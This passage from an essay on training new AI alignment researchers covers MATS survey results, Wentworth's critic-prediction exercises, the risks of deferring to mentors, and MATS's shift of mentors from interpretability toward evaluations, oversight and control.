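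The previous cohort had rated its improvement directly, with MATS reporting averages of 7.0 out of 10 for learning to revise a research direction and 5.9 for learning to develop a theory of impact. A 10 meant a significant improvement or a substantially developed ability, so these averages can't be compared with the later gains.

Newer data are less specific. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 former fellows how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was increased research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The first answer could cover anything from choosing problems to writing code. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS thinks the respondents were unusually engaged and successful.

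### Wentworth's exercises

In summer 2022, Wentworth tried to teach his MATS participants to judge their own plans. They built game trees by proposing, breaking and repairing plans for alignment. They also spent two days on an exercise called "train a shoulder John", practising predicting what he would say about an idea, and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. The exercise was meant to help them imagine a critic's objections when the critic was absent. They also argued about plans in teams, and most changed problems several times.

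Wentworth tentatively guessed that the programme saved the typical participant about three of the five years he thought most newcomers needed, because participants' project ideas seemed about as good as those of people three years further along.

He had no comparison group, and he was judging about a dozen people good enough to get into the programme. They all did every exercise, so even a real improvement couldn't be credited to any one exercise. The larger problem is that he both taught and judged the participants. After two days of learning to predict his objections, they would propose ideas he objected to less, whether or not those ideas were more likely to reduce risk.

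A fairer test would use a judge who disagrees with Wentworth about alignment. The judge would compare his participants' ideas with those of similar newcomers who hadn't done the exercises, without knowing which were which. This would need only written proposals and a few days of somebody's time. Wentworth thought the prediction exercises required too many resources for most groups to copy, but most of the other material could be used with many more people.

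Alignment researcher Jan Kulveit worried that participants might also absorb the critic's way of thinking. He commented that the field had probably been harmed because too many people had trained an imaginary Yudkowsky in their heads, which led them to think in a crude version of his concepts. He thought that keeping the imagined critic separate from one's own thinking was possibly the most important part of such an exercise.

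Wentworth replied that he had described the critic as an advisor for this reason. He said he had several times disagreed with a participant who then told him that their imaginary version of him had said the same thing. They had predicted his opinion correctly and still disagreed with it. He accepted that this wasn't quite direct evidence that they had kept their own way of thinking.

It is good evidence against simple deference, but Kulveit is concerned about more than deference. People can reject a critic's conclusions and still accept how the critic divides up the problem. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* gives the example of newcomers who hear that alignment consists of "inner" and "outer" alignment and set out to solve each part, forgetting that the division is only one model of the problem. Two of them could disagree about which part is harder without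 questioning the division.

Newcomers could reduce this risk by learning to predict what two critics who disagree would say. Wentworth and Perez, for instance, would probably raise very different objections to a quick experiment on whether a model can tell it is being tested. A newcomer who can anticipate both has to decide which objection matters more, and can't do so by copying either critic.

### Borrowed agendas and crowded topics

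Deference can also leave newcomers with a project they can't justify. The sixth trap in *7 traps* is working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment. One of its two examples, from 2022, is research on circuits, which Nanda listed as a fad three years later.

According to the guide, this makes the research itself harder, because the newcomer doesn't know what constraints a solution has to meet. Suppose a mentor asks a fellow to make a deception probe cheaper. A fellow who doesn't know that the developer wants to run it on every reply might spend a month reducing the cost of training the probe, which the developer pays only once, and ignore the cost of running it.

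A mentor may never notice a misunderstanding if the fellow is too deferential to ask questions. Deference also makes it easy to read too much into a mentor's approval, as the True Names team did when Wentworth praised their plan. A fellow can ask what result would persuade the mentor to abandon the agenda. The answer will show what the agenda depends on, or suggest that the mentor hasn't worked that out.

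*7 traps* also warns against going too far in the opposite direction. A fellow who won't start until they have independently verified a mentor's whole view of AI risk may use up the fellowship. It seems reasonable to accept a good mentor's project provisionally and spend a day in the first two weeks writing out its theory of impact. A day is about as long as MATS expects the research plan to take, and the first two weeks are early enough to change the project.

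When many newcomers trust the same few people, they tend to work on the same topics. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the presentations at the end of MATS were about interpretability. At the time, MATS had about 60 fellows and estimated that the field had around 500 technical researchers, so its choice of mentors could noticeably change what the field worked on. MATS decided to support less interpretability and more work on evaluations, oversight and control.

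The effect was visible a year later. In winter 2024–25, interpretability researchers made up 28% of mentor applicants but only 18% of those MATS accepted, and they supervised 23% of the fellows. Oversight and control researchers made up 21% of applicants but 29% of accepted mentors, and they supervised 31% of the fellows. This was an improvement if the advisors were right about which research matters most, but otherwise MATS replaced one crowded topic with another.

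Some concentration on popular topics is useful, because it gives newcomers tools, mentors and earlier results to build on. But their projects may all depend on one assumption and fail together, which was Wentworth's objection to funding every newcomer.

A programme that wants more variety could consider how much its advisors disagree. Suppose four advisors rate one prospective mentor 9, 9, 3 and 3, and another 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6, which is in the range where MATS picks some mentors to broaden its research. The first is probably the better choice for adding variety, because two advisors think the work is excellent and the other two might be missing something.
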